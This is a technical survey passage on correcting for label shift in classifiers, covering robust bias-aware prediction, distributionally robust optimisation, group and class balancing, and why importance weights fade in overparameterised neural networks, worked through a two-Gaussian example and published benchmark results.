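| Model | Threshold | Target error | Target log loss (bits) |
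|---|---|---|---|
| Source posterior | 0 | 15.9% | 0.51 |
| Robust classifier, refitted | 0.29 | 11.3% | 0.66 |
| Correct target posterior | 1.10 | 7.0% | 0.26 |

The robust classifier makes fewer errors than the uncorrected one, but its log loss, the quantity it was designed to control, is worse. Most of this loss comes from negatives to the right of the threshold, which it classifies as positive with high confidence. A model that ignored x and always gave "positive" a probability of 10% would have a log loss of 0.47, lower than either classifier's.

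This result is possible for a worst-case method because the adversary can choose only among posteriors that match the source statistics, and the true target posterior does not match them. Averaged over the source inputs, the true posterior gives "positive" a probability of about 26%, while the constant feature requires 50%. The method guarantees that, apart from sampling error, the target log loss will not exceed the entropy of its own predictions. In this example that entropy is 0.56 bits, but the actual loss is 0.66. The next family of methods guards against the worst distribution in a stated set, so it also depends on whether that set contains the real target.

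More features would not help. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) uses kernels to impose a very large set of constraints, which restricts the adversary and makes the predictions less vague. The paper proves that with a sufficiently rich kernel, the error approaches the lowest possible on the target, provided that the density ratio is accurate and the posterior is the same in source and target. Under label shift, the extra constraints pull the classifier towards the source posterior. In the two-Gaussian example, the threshold would return to zero and the error to 15.9%, removing the accidental improvement from refitting.

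#### Adding the target proportions as a constraint

In their reply to the reviewers, Liu and Ziebart suggested that a developer with extra knowledge, such as the target's class proportions, could add it as a constraint. A constraint on these proportions is an average over q(x), so dividing by q(x) in the derivation above leaves its multiplier unscaled. Each class's score becomes (p(x)/q(x)) θ_y·φ(x) plus a constant for that class, the kind of term that label shift requires.

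However, the target proportions would conflict with the old constraints, which come from the source statistics. In the two-Gaussian example, the predictions would have to average 50% positive over the source inputs and 10% over the target inputs. If they average 50% over the source inputs, the lowest possible target average is about 23%, which a classifier reaches by predicting "positive" with certainty above zero and "negative" with certainty below it. The developer would therefore have to replace the source statistics as well as add the target proportions.

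### The deep version

The original method needs the density ratio in advance, which is hard to obtain for images. Wang, Liu and colleagues train a domain classifier and an image classifier together in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration Under Domain Shift* (2020), later revised as *Learning Calibrated Uncertainties for Domain Shift* (IJCAI 2023). Each training batch has equal numbers of source and target images, so the domain classifier's odds of source versus target are an estimate of p(x)/q(x). The image classifier multiplies its scores by this estimate.

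The domain classifier learns both from a signal that rewards it for telling the domains apart and from the image classifier's loss. The second signal helps keep the ratios moderate, generally between 0.1 and 10, but it also means they are no longer pure estimates of the density ratio. The revised version acknowledges this, and also that the ratios are the inverse of those in other methods.

#### Class regularisation

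Wang and colleagues add what they call class regularisation, which can sound like a correction for class proportions. Write s_y for the score of class y after multiplication by the ratio, and r for a setting between 0 and 1. In training, the score of the correct class changes from s_y to

(s_y + r)/(1 + r),

which raises scores below 1 and lowers scores above 1. The other classes keep their scores. The purpose is to prevent extreme confidence, as in label smoothing, a common technique that trains a network towards slightly less than full certainty.

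At test time the correct class is unknown, so the formula applies to every class. The term r/(1 + r) is then the same for all classes and cancels when the probabilities are normalised. This leaves s_y/(1 + r), which makes the probabilities more even without changing their order. The formula contains no estimate of q(y), and the same r applies whether a class has doubled or halved in frequency.

### Results on VisDA

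The VisDA benchmark tests whether a model trained on synthetic renderings of objects in 12 categories can recognise those categories in real photographs. On its own, the deep method raised accuracy from 55.0% to 62.8% and reduced expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 9.58% to 2.15%. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one constant, achieved 2.14% using target labels. The results table lists its accuracy as 77.1%, but dividing by a constant cannot change which class scores highest, so this baseline must have used a different model or different images, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

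For their main result, Wang and colleagues combined the method with self-training, in which a model labels the target images it is most confident about, adds them to its training set and repeats. The combination reached 85.25%, compared with 84.21% for the best earlier self-training method from the same starting network, and they described it as the state of the art in 2020. The full method also did better than versions that removed class regularisation or fixed every ratio at 1.

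VisDA's class proportions also change. The standard protocol, which *COSMO* (2026) still follows, uses 152,397 source images and 55,388 target images. According to the counts in *VisDA* (2017), the paper that introduced the dataset, cars rise from 8.4% of source images (12,800) to 18.8% of target images (10,401), while knives fall from 9.3% to 3.7%. This large change in proportions is not pure label shift, because a rendered car also looks different from a photographed one.

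The headline accuracy mostly hides this because it is the plain average of the 12 class accuracies, so knives count as much as cars. The method beat its closest rival on knives, by 95.3% to 92.4%, but lost on cars, by 77.2% to 84.4%. Weighting each class by its number of target images would shrink the overall lead from about one point to at most 0.6 points. The benchmark result is therefore evidence that scaling confidence helps self-training across a change of image style, but it provides little evidence about how well the method handles new class proportions.

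### Calibration on ImageNetV2

Wang and colleagues also trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the same categories. They grouped the test images by human selection frequency, the share of people who picked an image as an example of its category. Calibration error fell from 0.269 to 0.013 for the images people chose least often, and from 0.032 to 0.002 for those they chose most often. Temperature scaling barely improved on the uncorrected model in any group.

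The evidence that the ratio itself distinguishes difficult images is weaker. The paper reports that the ratio correlates with human selection frequency, but for one modern network, DenseNet121, it averaged 0.657 for images with low selection frequency and 0.665 for the rest. For ResNet50, the averages were 1.797 and 1.804. The older VGG-19 showed a larger difference between the least often selected images and the others, but its ratios peaked in the second of five groups and then declined.

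### The authors' check on covariate shift

Wang and colleagues did test whether their main assumption held on VisDA. In this report's notation, they computed the gap

p(x)/q(x) − p(x, y)/q(x, y),

using the network's internal features in place of x and a separate ratio estimator for each class. The gap is zero under covariate shift. Under label shift the second ratio is 1/v(y), and the gap generally isn't zero. At x = 2 in the two-Gaussian example, it is about −0.6 for positives and +3.8 for negatives.

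On VisDA, the gap shrank as self-training went on. The paper concludes that covariate shift may not hold at first but that self-training brings the data closer to it. Some of the shrinkage may occur simply because self-training adds target images to the source set, which makes the two sets more alike. The check also needs target labels, which a benchmark has. A developer with only unlabelled target data would have to use the model's own predictions, which reflect the posterior that the check is meant to test.

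The paper warns that its estimated density ratios may not match the true ones and should not be used where the true ratios are essential. It leaves relaxing the assumptions and studying other kinds of shift to future work.

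## Worst-case reweighting over divergence balls, groups and class proportions

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does without an estimate of the target. The developer names a set of distributions U, the uncertainty set, and trains the classifier to do as well as possible on the worst member of the set:

min over f, max over q in U of E_q[ℓ(f(x), y)].

The game resembles the one behind the robust bias-aware classifier, but here the adversary may change more than the labels. Since an average under q is a weighted average under p, the adversary in effect chooses weights for the training examples. If the real target distribution lies in U, the loss on it cannot exceed the worst-case loss, which the developer can estimate from source data alone. There is no guarantee for targets outside U. Under label shift, a DRO method therefore needs a set that contains the distribution with the new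 class proportions and the old p(x|y), without containing too much else.

### Balls around the joint distribution

The broadest sets contain every joint distribution of x and y that is close enough to the source. Closeness usually means a small f-divergence, E_p[φ(q(x, y)/p(x, y))], where φ is convex and φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Under label shift the ratio q(x, y)/p(x, y) equals v(y), so the divergence depends only on the class proportions. In the two-Gaussian example the KL divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 ≈ 0.37, so every KL ball with at least that radius contains the target.

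Another version caps the ratio, so that no case can become more than 1/α times as common. The adversary then maximizes the loss by spreading all the probability over the fraction α of cases with the highest loss. The average loss over those cases is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from portfolio management. The largest class ratio in the example is 1.8, so the set of distributions the cap allows contains the target whenever α is at most 1/1.8, about 56%.

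Both sets can therefore cover a label shift, but they also cover many other shifts. The experiments in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) used a KL ball of radius 0.5. A ball of that size around the two-Gaussian source also contains a distribution in which positives and negatives both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the input carries no information about the label and no classifier can do better than chance.

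#### When robust training returns the ordinary classifier

Hu and colleagues proved that training against an f-divergence ball tends to produce the classifier that is best for the source. The argument is simplest when each case has a loss of 0 if classified correctly and 1 if not. The adversary can then raise the expected loss only by moving probability from correctly classified cases to misclassified ones, and the limit on how much it can move depends only on the source error rate. The classifier with the lowest source error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, unless the worst-case error has reached 100%.

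The table works this out for a KL ball of radius 0.5 in the two-Gaussian example.

| Threshold | Source error | Worst-case error in the ball | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 60% | 15.9% |
| 1.10 | 27.9% | 76% | 7.0% |

The true target is inside the ball, and 1.10 is the best threshold for it. Zero still does better under the worst-case criterion, which evaluates each classifier on a population made up mostly of the examples it misclassifies.

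Another of the paper's theorems covers smooth losses used in training, including log loss. With a fully flexible model, unlimited data and a differentiable φ, robust training again yields the predictions of the best source classifier. At each input, the adversary adds weight to the label with the larger loss, which is the one the classifier rates less likely. This lowers the classifier's confidence but doesn't change its prediction, because if the prediction changed, the adversary would add weight to the other label instead. With log loss and a KL ball, solving directly for the flexible model's score gives the source score divided by a constant that is the same at every input, until the ball is so large that every prediction becomes 50%. This division can't correct for label shift, which requires adding a constant to the score.

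With a limited model and finite data, robust training can move the boundary. For binary classification, Hu and colleagues showed that any solution it converges to is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to badly misclassified examples. An example can have a high loss because it belongs to a rare class, is unusual, or was labelled wrongly, and the weights do not distinguish these cases. At x = −2 in the two-Gaussian source, 1.8% of cases are positive. If 2% of all labels are wrong, slightly more than half of the examples labelled positive there are actually negative, and they get the same extra weight as the true positives.

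In Hu and colleagues' experiments with linear models on eight datasets, ball training did not reliably make classifiers robust to label shift, even though the ball contained that shift. On unshifted test data, the ball-trained classifiers made more errors than ordinary ones on all eight datasets. When the researchers changed the test set's class proportions in the most damaging way that a KL limit of 0.5 allowed, ball training did worse than ordinary training on five datasets, equally well on one and better on two.

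### Sets that vary only the inputs

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, narrowed the uncertainty set so that the adversary could not upweight points just because they were noisy. They illustrate the problem with a regression line that has to pass through the origin. On the right, where 85% of the points lie, the outcome rises with x but is very noisy. On the left, it rises as x falls, without noise, so no single line fits both sides. Ordinary training fits the right and has an average loss of 1 on the left, against about 0.8 on the right. CVaR of the individual losses mostly selects points on the right whose noise no line could predict.

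Their remedy is to let the adversary choose only a subpopulation of inputs. The set contains each q(x) for which

p(x) = a q(x) + (1 − a) r(x)

for some other distribution r and some share a of at least α, while p(y|x) stays fixed. The worst-case loss is then the CVaR of the average loss at each input, and noise that averages out no longer attracts weight. In the regression example the adversary now selects the left side, and the best line is nearly flat, which serves both sides about equally. In a simulation with a 15% minority, the method's loss stayed within 1.2 times that of a model that knew the two groups, whatever size of worst subpopulation Duchi and colleagues tested.

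Every distribution in this set has the source posterior, so no value of α makes the set include a label-shifted target whose classes overlap. In the two-Gaussian example, a set with α at or below 56% contains the target's exact distribution of inputs, but with 28% positives instead of the target's 10%. As with density-ratio weights, a flexible model still learns the source posterior, so the threshold stays at zero and the error at 15.9%.

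Most datasets have only one label per input, so Duchi and colleagues estimate average losses by assuming that they change smoothly with x and sharing losses between neighbouring examples. This keeps a single mislabelled example from receiving a large weight. But it also keeps a real positive among many negatives from receiving one, because the method pools that example's high loss with the low losses around it.

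The paper also considers cases where the posterior changes, such as predicting reoffending when unrecorded factors like income or location may differ between groups. An extended version of the method assumes that knowing the unrecorded factor would change the average loss at any input by at most δ. Setting δ to zero gives the original method, and letting it grow without limit gives the joint set. Label shift fits this scheme if the label itself is the unrecorded factor, but then δ has to be very large. At x = 3 in the two-Gaussian example, the source classifier is almost always right, but it is always wrong when the label is negative. With a loss between 0 and 1, δ would have to be nearly 1, which removes almost all of the protection against noise.

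### Mixtures of named groups

If the developer can name the groups whose shares may change, the adversary needs no freedom beyond those shares. Sagawa and colleagues proposed this as Group DRO in 2019. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, write its objective as

min over f, max over m of Σ m_g L_g(f),

where L_g is the average loss in group g and the shares m_g add up to 1. The largest value always comes from putting the whole share on the group with the highest loss. In training, the method moves weight gradually towards whichever groups are doing badly.

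The uncertainty set consists of all mixtures of the group distributions, so what it covers depends on how the developer defined the groups. Suppose the groups are two hospitals where 5% and 20% of patients have a disease. Mixtures can have any disease rate from 5% to 20% but none outside that range, and a mixture with a higher rate also has more patients with the second hospital's scanners and age profile. If both hospitals have the same disease rate, every mixture has that rate too.

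Groups defined by class give a set that contains every label shift among the source's classes and no other kind of shift. Groups that combine class with an attribute, such as "blond men", give a set that contains the same label shifts and also changes in how common the attribute is within each class.

### Sets that vary only the class proportions

With classes as the groups, we can calculate the price of robustness. If a share π of the target is positive, a classifier's error is

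(1 − π) × (share of negatives it flags) + π × (share of positives it misses).

This is linear in π, so the worst case is always at one end of the permitted range. To protect against every possible π, the developer must minimize the larger of the two error shares, which in the two-Gaussian example means making them equal. The threshold is then zero and the error is 15.9% for any class proportions, compared with 7.0% for a developer who knows that 10% of cases are positive.

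| What the developer assumes about positives | Threshold | Error at 10% positives | Worst error at any share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share is possible | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| At most 30% | 0.42 | 9.8% | 28.2% |
| Exactly 10% | 1.10 | 7.0% | 53.9% |

Even a rough upper limit on the share of positives recovers about two thirds of the difference. A KL ball around the source proportions would not help at any radius, because the source is balanced. Any ball that allows 10% positives also allows 90%, so the threshold stays at zero. The developer has to know which way the proportions will move to benefit.

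Robust training helps when the source is imbalanced and the target contains more of the rarer class. If 10% of the source were positive, ordinary training would choose a threshold of 1.10 and misclassify 27.9% of a target that was half positive. The robust classifier would misclassify 15.9%.

#### Tests on small datasets

Hu and colleagues proposed a restricted set of this kind to fix the problem with joint balls. The developer divides the training data into groups, for instance by class, and the adversary may reweight only whole groups, within a divergence radius δ. For one choice of divergence and a small enough δ, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus √δ times the standard deviation of the group losses. Training therefore favours classifiers that do about equally well on every group.

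With classes as the groups, this lowered the worst-case error on seven of the eight datasets. On *adult*, a census dataset, the worst-case error fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the unshifted error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. On *satimage*, a set of satellite measurements, the unshifted error rose from 25.2% to 32.2% and the worst-case error went from 39.5% to 39.6%. The evaluation used the same divergence and radius as the training, which is the most favourable test for the method.

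*Investigating Group Distributionally Robust Optimization for Deep Imbalanced Learning* (Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues, 2023) tests group DRO without the shift in class proportions that it protects against. Neural networks were trained on 19 imbalanced tabular datasets, with the two classes as groups, and tested on data with the same imbalance. Group DRO did better than ordinary training on all but three datasets by the geometric mean of the two class accuracies, which does not depend on class proportions. The F1 score penalises false alarms, so it depends on how rare the positives are. By F1, ordinary training did better on ten of the thirteen less imbalanced datasets, and duplicating rare-class examples had the best average of all the methods.

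#### AdvShift on ImageNet and CIFAR-100

Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, applied the idea to large image datasets. One of their motivating cases is a vehicle camera, for which the mix of objects changes as the car crosses a city and retraining for every street is impractical. Their objective is

min over f, max over π of Σ π(y) L_y(f), with KL(π, p(y)) ≤ r,

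where L_y is the average loss on class y. A radius of r = ∞ gives Group DRO with classes as groups.

The obvious algorithm would adjust π and then project it back into the ball after every step. With 1,000 classes, one projection took Zhang and colleagues more than a minute, and 100,000 training steps would have needed over two months for the projections alone. Their algorithm, AdvShift, avoids projection:

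1. Draw a batch of examples as usual and weight each one by π(y)/p(y), the adversary's class ratio.
2. Update the network on the weighted batch.
3. Multiply each π(y) by the exponential of a step size times the loss on class y in the batch, so that badly classified classes gain weight.
4. If π has left the ball, pull it back by using the geometric mean of the current and source proportions in step 3. Then rescale the shares to add up to 1.

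They also capped the class losses at 2, because the exponential makes the weights sensitive to noise in a batch. A small constant added to π keeps it away from the most extreme proportions, where the KL divergence makes the updates unstable.

In the main test, they trained a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet. Its average error was about 24%, but its error on some classes reached about 80%. After training, they searched for the class proportions that maximised the validation error within a chosen KL distance, and repeated this over a range of distances. AdvShift cut this worst-case error by about 2.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training, averaged over ten runs. The reduction was about 8 points on the training images, so most of the benefit did not carry over to new images. AdvShift also beat class-balanced training and an earlier method that allows any class proportions. That method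 either adapted too slowly to matter or became unstable. On CIFAR-100, with a network too small to fit its training data perfectly, AdvShift again improved results consistently, though the earlier method matched it when the permitted shift was large.

Because the evaluation only reweights the classes of a single validation set, it tests only label shift. The shifts are extreme, with nearly all the weight falling on a few hard classes at a KL distance of 3. Yet the best training radius was only 0.1, and larger radii made training unstable. In a balanced two-class problem, a radius of 0.1 covers class shares from about 28% to 72%, which excludes the 10% target of the two-Gaussian example. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the training radius does not correspond to the model's actual level of robustness.

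The three classes with the highest error (cassette player, maillot and water jug) had equal numbers of training images, so the hard classes were not the rare ones. AdvShift therefore protects against difficult classes becoming common, but it does little for a developer who expects a particular easy class to become common.

Zhang and colleagues took the worst-case class proportions for an ordinary network and trained a new network with them as fixed weights from the start. The new network did much worse on the easy classes. They suggest that it had to learn difficult patterns too early.

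### Fixed balancing as an alternative

Fixed weights can still work well when the developer simply makes the classes or groups equal. Idrissi and colleagues compared Group DRO with this kind of balancing on four benchmarks, each of which has an attribute that often goes with the class but does not determine it:

- CelebA asks whether a celebrity is blond, and most of the blond people in it are women.
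- Waterbirds asks whether a bird is a land or water species, and the background usually matches.
- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence contradicts another, and contradictions often contain words such as "never".
- CivilComments asks whether a comment is toxic, and toxic comments mention identity groups more often.

Each combination of class and attribute is a group. The score is accuracy on the worst group, which equals accuracy on the worst mixture in Group DRO's uncertainty set. Reweighting draws examples so that each class or group appears equally often, while subsampling discards examples until every class or group is the same size as the smallest.

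| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Class reweighting | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
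| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO has the best average, but its lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three benchmarks it averages 81.3%, against 82.2% for group subsampling, which took 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI differs because the misleading words occur in only a small part of the data, so full balancing throws away a lot of data to fix a mild problem.

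Idrissi and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings and stopping point for every method in the comparison. When they chose by average accuracy instead, Group DRO lost 14.9 points and group subsampling lost 10.4, far more than the 1.7 points that separate the two methods.

#### When class balancing harms the worst group

Class balancing needs no group labels and is the right weighting when the target has equally common classes and unchanged p(x|y). But it can reduce the weight of a small group inside a large class. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found this on Waterbirds, where landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.31 to 1 and few landbirds appear against water. These few make up 184 of 4,795 training images, or 3.8%, based on the group sizes that Idrissi and colleagues list. Any form of class balancing reduces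 their weight to 2.5%. Balancing by subsampling also leaves only about 56 distinct images of them, and worst-group accuracy fell.

On CelebA, the small group, blond men, belongs to the small class. Balancing the classes raises the group's weight from 0.9% to 2.9%, and subsampling helped. Reweighting should have the same effect on average, but it repeatedly shows the network the same few blond men. On both CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy with reweighting collapsed during long training until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe the network overfits to the repeated examples. They trained about three times longer than usual on CelebA, and well-tuned early stopping appears to prevent the collapse. This may explain why Idrissi and colleagues got good results from reweighting and advised against class subsampling.

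LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise that discards part of the larger class, down to a ratio such as 2:1 or 3:1, and reweights the remaining data. It had the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while plain subsampling remained best on CelebA (74.1%). The developer still has to choose the method and the ratio, but choosing by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, led to the same choices as choosing by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets.

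## How class imbalance in the source data weakens weighting

If label shift is the only change and the developer knows the target's class proportions, the class ratios v(y) = q(y)/p(y) are the correct training weights. They can still fail when a class is rare in the source, because its few examples carry so much weight that the fitted model depends heavily on which ones the developer collected. In a neural network large enough to fit every training example, the weights may also have no lasting effect.

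### Effective sample size under class weights

The effective sample size is (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ². Suppose the source has n examples, of which n p(y) belong to class y and have weight v(y). The weights add up to n Σ p(y) v(y) = n Σ q(y) = n, and their squares add up to n Σ p(y) v(y)² = n Σ q(y)²/p(y). Hence

n_eff = n / Σ [q(y)²/p(y)].

Suppose a source sample has 10,000 examples, 1% of them positive, and the target has equal numbers of positives and negatives. Each of the 100 positives gets weight 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each of the 9,900 negatives gets 0.5/0.99 ≈ 0.505. The mean squared weight is 0.25/0.01 + 0.25/0.99 ≈ 25.25, so the effective sample size is about 10,000/25.25 ≈ 396.

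Nearly all of the loss comes from the shortage of positives. If n_y is the number of source examples in class y, the formula becomes 1/n_eff = Σ q(y)²/n_y. With 100 positives and a balanced target, n_eff stays below 400 no matter how many negatives the developer adds. Doubling the negatives raises n_eff from 396 to 398, while doubling the positives raises it to 784.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 15.9% of each class, as in the two-Gaussian example with a threshold of zero. If a developer estimates its target error from the 10,000 weighted source examples, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, the same as from 396 labelled target examples. With 10,000 labelled target examples, it would be about 0.4 points.

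Labelling mistakes also matter more, because each positive counts as much as 99 negatives. If annotators mislabel 1% of 9,900 negatives, 99 of them join the 100 true positives, and about half of the weight on the positive class goes to examples that are really negative.

When the source data include only 100 positives, they contain too little information about how positives vary, and no constant correction can make up for this. Class imbalance therefore differs from having unequal numbers of source and target examples, which only multiplies a domain classifier's odds by a known constant.

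### Capping, flattening and normalising the weights

Developers can cap or flatten class ratios, as they can with density ratios, which reduces variance but adds some bias. With two classes, we can calculate that bias because only the ratio between the two weights affects which classifier fits best. Changing that ratio amounts to training for a target with different class proportions.

The table uses the two-Gaussian example with 1% positives in the source and 50% in the target. The errors are for a flexible model with unlimited data, so they show only the bias. The effective sample sizes are for 10,000 examples.

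| Weights | Positive weight ÷ negative weight | Share of positives the model is fitted to | Target error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | 45.2% | 10,000 |
| Square root of v(y) | 9.9 | 9.1% | 28.7% | 5,995 |
| Relative ratio, limit 10 | 15.9 | 13.9% | 24.7% | 3,739 |
| v(y) capped at 10 | 19.8 | 16.7% | 22.9% | 2,874 |
| Full v(y) | 99 | 50% | 15.9% | 396 |

With two classes, these methods differ only in how they choose one number, the ratio in the second column. With many classes they differ more, because capping changes only the largest weights, while flattening changes all of them. In this example, capping at 10 multiplies the effective sample size by about seven but adds 7 percentage points of error that more data would not remove. Capping helps only if the noise from the full weights would add more error than that. Since the bias is known, a developer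 could also train a flexible model with mild weights and then correct its scores by adding a constant.

Normalising usually means dividing all the weights by their average. This changes neither the effective sample size nor the best classifier, though it rescales the loss relative to the learning rate and any penalty on the model's parameters. Normalising within each training batch adds bias. In random batches of 64 from this source, 53% would contain no positives, so the negatives would receive all the weight. Averaged over batches, the positives' share of the weight would fall from 50% to about 31%.

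### Why weights can stop mattering

With unlimited data and overlapping classes, both labels occur around every input, so the model has to trade off errors on one label against errors on the other, and the weights determine that tradeoff. In a finite set of images, each image usually occurs once, with one label, so a large enough network can fit them all without a tradeoff.

The simplest case has one negative example at x = 0 and one positive at x = 2. A linear classifier gives x the score k(x − b), so its boundary is at b and its slope is k. An example's margin m is its score, with the sign reversed for negatives, so that a correct prediction has a positive margin. The log loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to e^(−m) when m is large. If the positive has weight w and the negative has weight 1, the total loss is approximately

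w e^(−k(2 − b)) + e^(−kb),

and the best boundary for a given slope is b = 1 − log(w)/(2k).

With w = 99, the boundary is at 0.54 when k = 5 and at 0.95 when k = 50. Once both predictions are correct, a steeper slope always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing k and the boundary approaches the midpoint, 1, whatever the weight. Multiplying the loss by 99 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 99 ≈ 4.6, and this reduction becomes negligible as the margins grow without limit.

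Soudry and colleagues proved a general version for linear models on linearly separable data, which a straight boundary can divide without error. On such data, gradient descent on the log loss approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* why whole-number weights do not change this boundary. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and the extra copies do not change which examples are nearest.

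Training can approach this boundary very slowly. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended the result to any bounded positive weights and proved a bound on the remaining gap that shrinks as 1/log t after t training steps. Halving the bound can require squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The weights can therefore affect the boundary long after the training error reaches zero. If the classes overlap so that no straight boundary separates them, the weights affect where the learned boundary falls however long training lasts.

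### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

These theorems cover linear models. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the same thing happens in ordinary neural networks. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number had no clear relation to the weights.

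The networks also mostly agreed on individual images. For each of the 17 weightings, a majority vote over nine random starts determined the label of each test image. On average, 82% of the weightings gave an image the same label. Among networks with the same weighting but different random starts, agreement was 78%. The vote removes some random variation, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that changing the weighting had little effect on the final classifier.

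Label shift changes the posterior only where classes overlap, and cats and dogs rarely look the same, so one could argue that the weights should not have changed the predictions. Byrd and Lipton tested this objection by flipping 5% of the training labels, which makes the true classes overlap. The network could still fit the noisy training set, and the weights still had little effect.

They also simulated label shift with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, giving one class a different weight in both training and testing. Weighting improved the weighted test accuracy early on, but the benefit faded with further training. Some networks took up to 200 passes to settle. When Lipton and colleagues used weights to correct for label shift, they trained for only 10 passes, so they may have stopped while the weights still had an effect. The same may be true of many language models. Developers usually fine-tune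 BERT, a pretrained language model, for three or four passes, but in a test on recognising paraphrases, its predictions under the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to stabilise.

Removing examples had a more lasting effect than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. They suggest subsampling as an alternative when the training set is large. In the example with 100 positives, subsampling to balance the classes would leave 200 examples, about half the effective sample size of full weighting.

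### Regularisation and early stopping

L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, stops the margins from growing without limit. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, it restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The weights still affected a residual network after 1,000 passes when it used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, but not when it didn't. Byrd and Lipton could not explain how batch normalisation preserved the effect.

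They were also uneasy about relying on L2 regularisation. The class ratios are meant to determine how much each class counts, but their effect on the network then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, found that L2 regularisation restored the weights' effect on a two-class CIFAR-10 task, but not when the training classes were imbalanced.

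Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain why a weak penalty may have no effect. Their theory covers weights that change during training, including those of Group DRO. For a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples, each training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable this way fits every label. Training that reaches zero error therefore ends at those parameters, whatever weights it used.

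Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed weights and Group DRO all reached the same parameters, and adding a small L2 penalty made no difference. A penalty 100 times larger produced different solutions, but none of them fitted the training data perfectly. For very wide networks trained with squared loss, they also proved that if the regularised model's training loss stays below ε, its outputs differ from those of ordinary training by at most the order of √ε. Regularisation therefore has to worsen the training fit noticeably before the weights can matter much. The proof also assumes long training, so it does not rule out a benefit from stopping early.

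#### Why weighting helps early

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied the benefit of re-weighting the loss with four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 training images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the two common classes by step 40, common from rare classes by step 150, and the two rare classes from each other only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it made all three distinctions by about step 70.

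One explanation for why networks learn common classes before rare ones comes from a simplified network in which the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the matrix of training labels. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, distinctions among the common classes are √R times stronger. With R = 100, the network would take ten times as long to learn distinctions among the rare classes. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency cancel this difference in learning time, but the final solution is the same with or without them.

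In this theory, square-root weights help because they balance the speed of learning. They are not the correct weights for estimating the loss on a balanced target, so stopping early with them does not guarantee the right posterior. The developer also has to choose the best stopping time, which requires validation data that represent the target's class proportions.

Another option is to retrain only the last layer of a network. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weighting in this setting when the model has too few parameters to fit every example, so the weights still have an effect. But if the retraining data has only a few hundred examples and thousands of features, even the last layer may be able to separate the classes perfectly.

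### Training losses that change the final boundary

Wang and colleagues blame the shape of the log loss for the disappearing weights, rather than the size of the network. Their alternative is a loss that falls more slowly for large margins, such as 1/m^α for some positive α. In the example with two points, α = 1 gives the total loss

w/(k(2 − b)) + 1/(kb),

and the best boundary is b = 2/(1 + √w). The slope k cancels out. With w = 99, the boundary stays at 0.18 however steep the classifier becomes, leaving much more room around the positive example.

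They also analysed high-dimensional data with two clusters, imbalanced in the source and balanced in the target. If the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin classifier has a target error of at least one in eight. With the slower-falling loss and suitable weights, the error can approach zero. The theorem for α = 1 requires weights close to the cube of the unbiased ratio, so a 10:1 imbalance needs a weight of about 1,000. The cube balances the two classes' influence on the parameters throughout training, which the unbiased ratio does not do with this loss.

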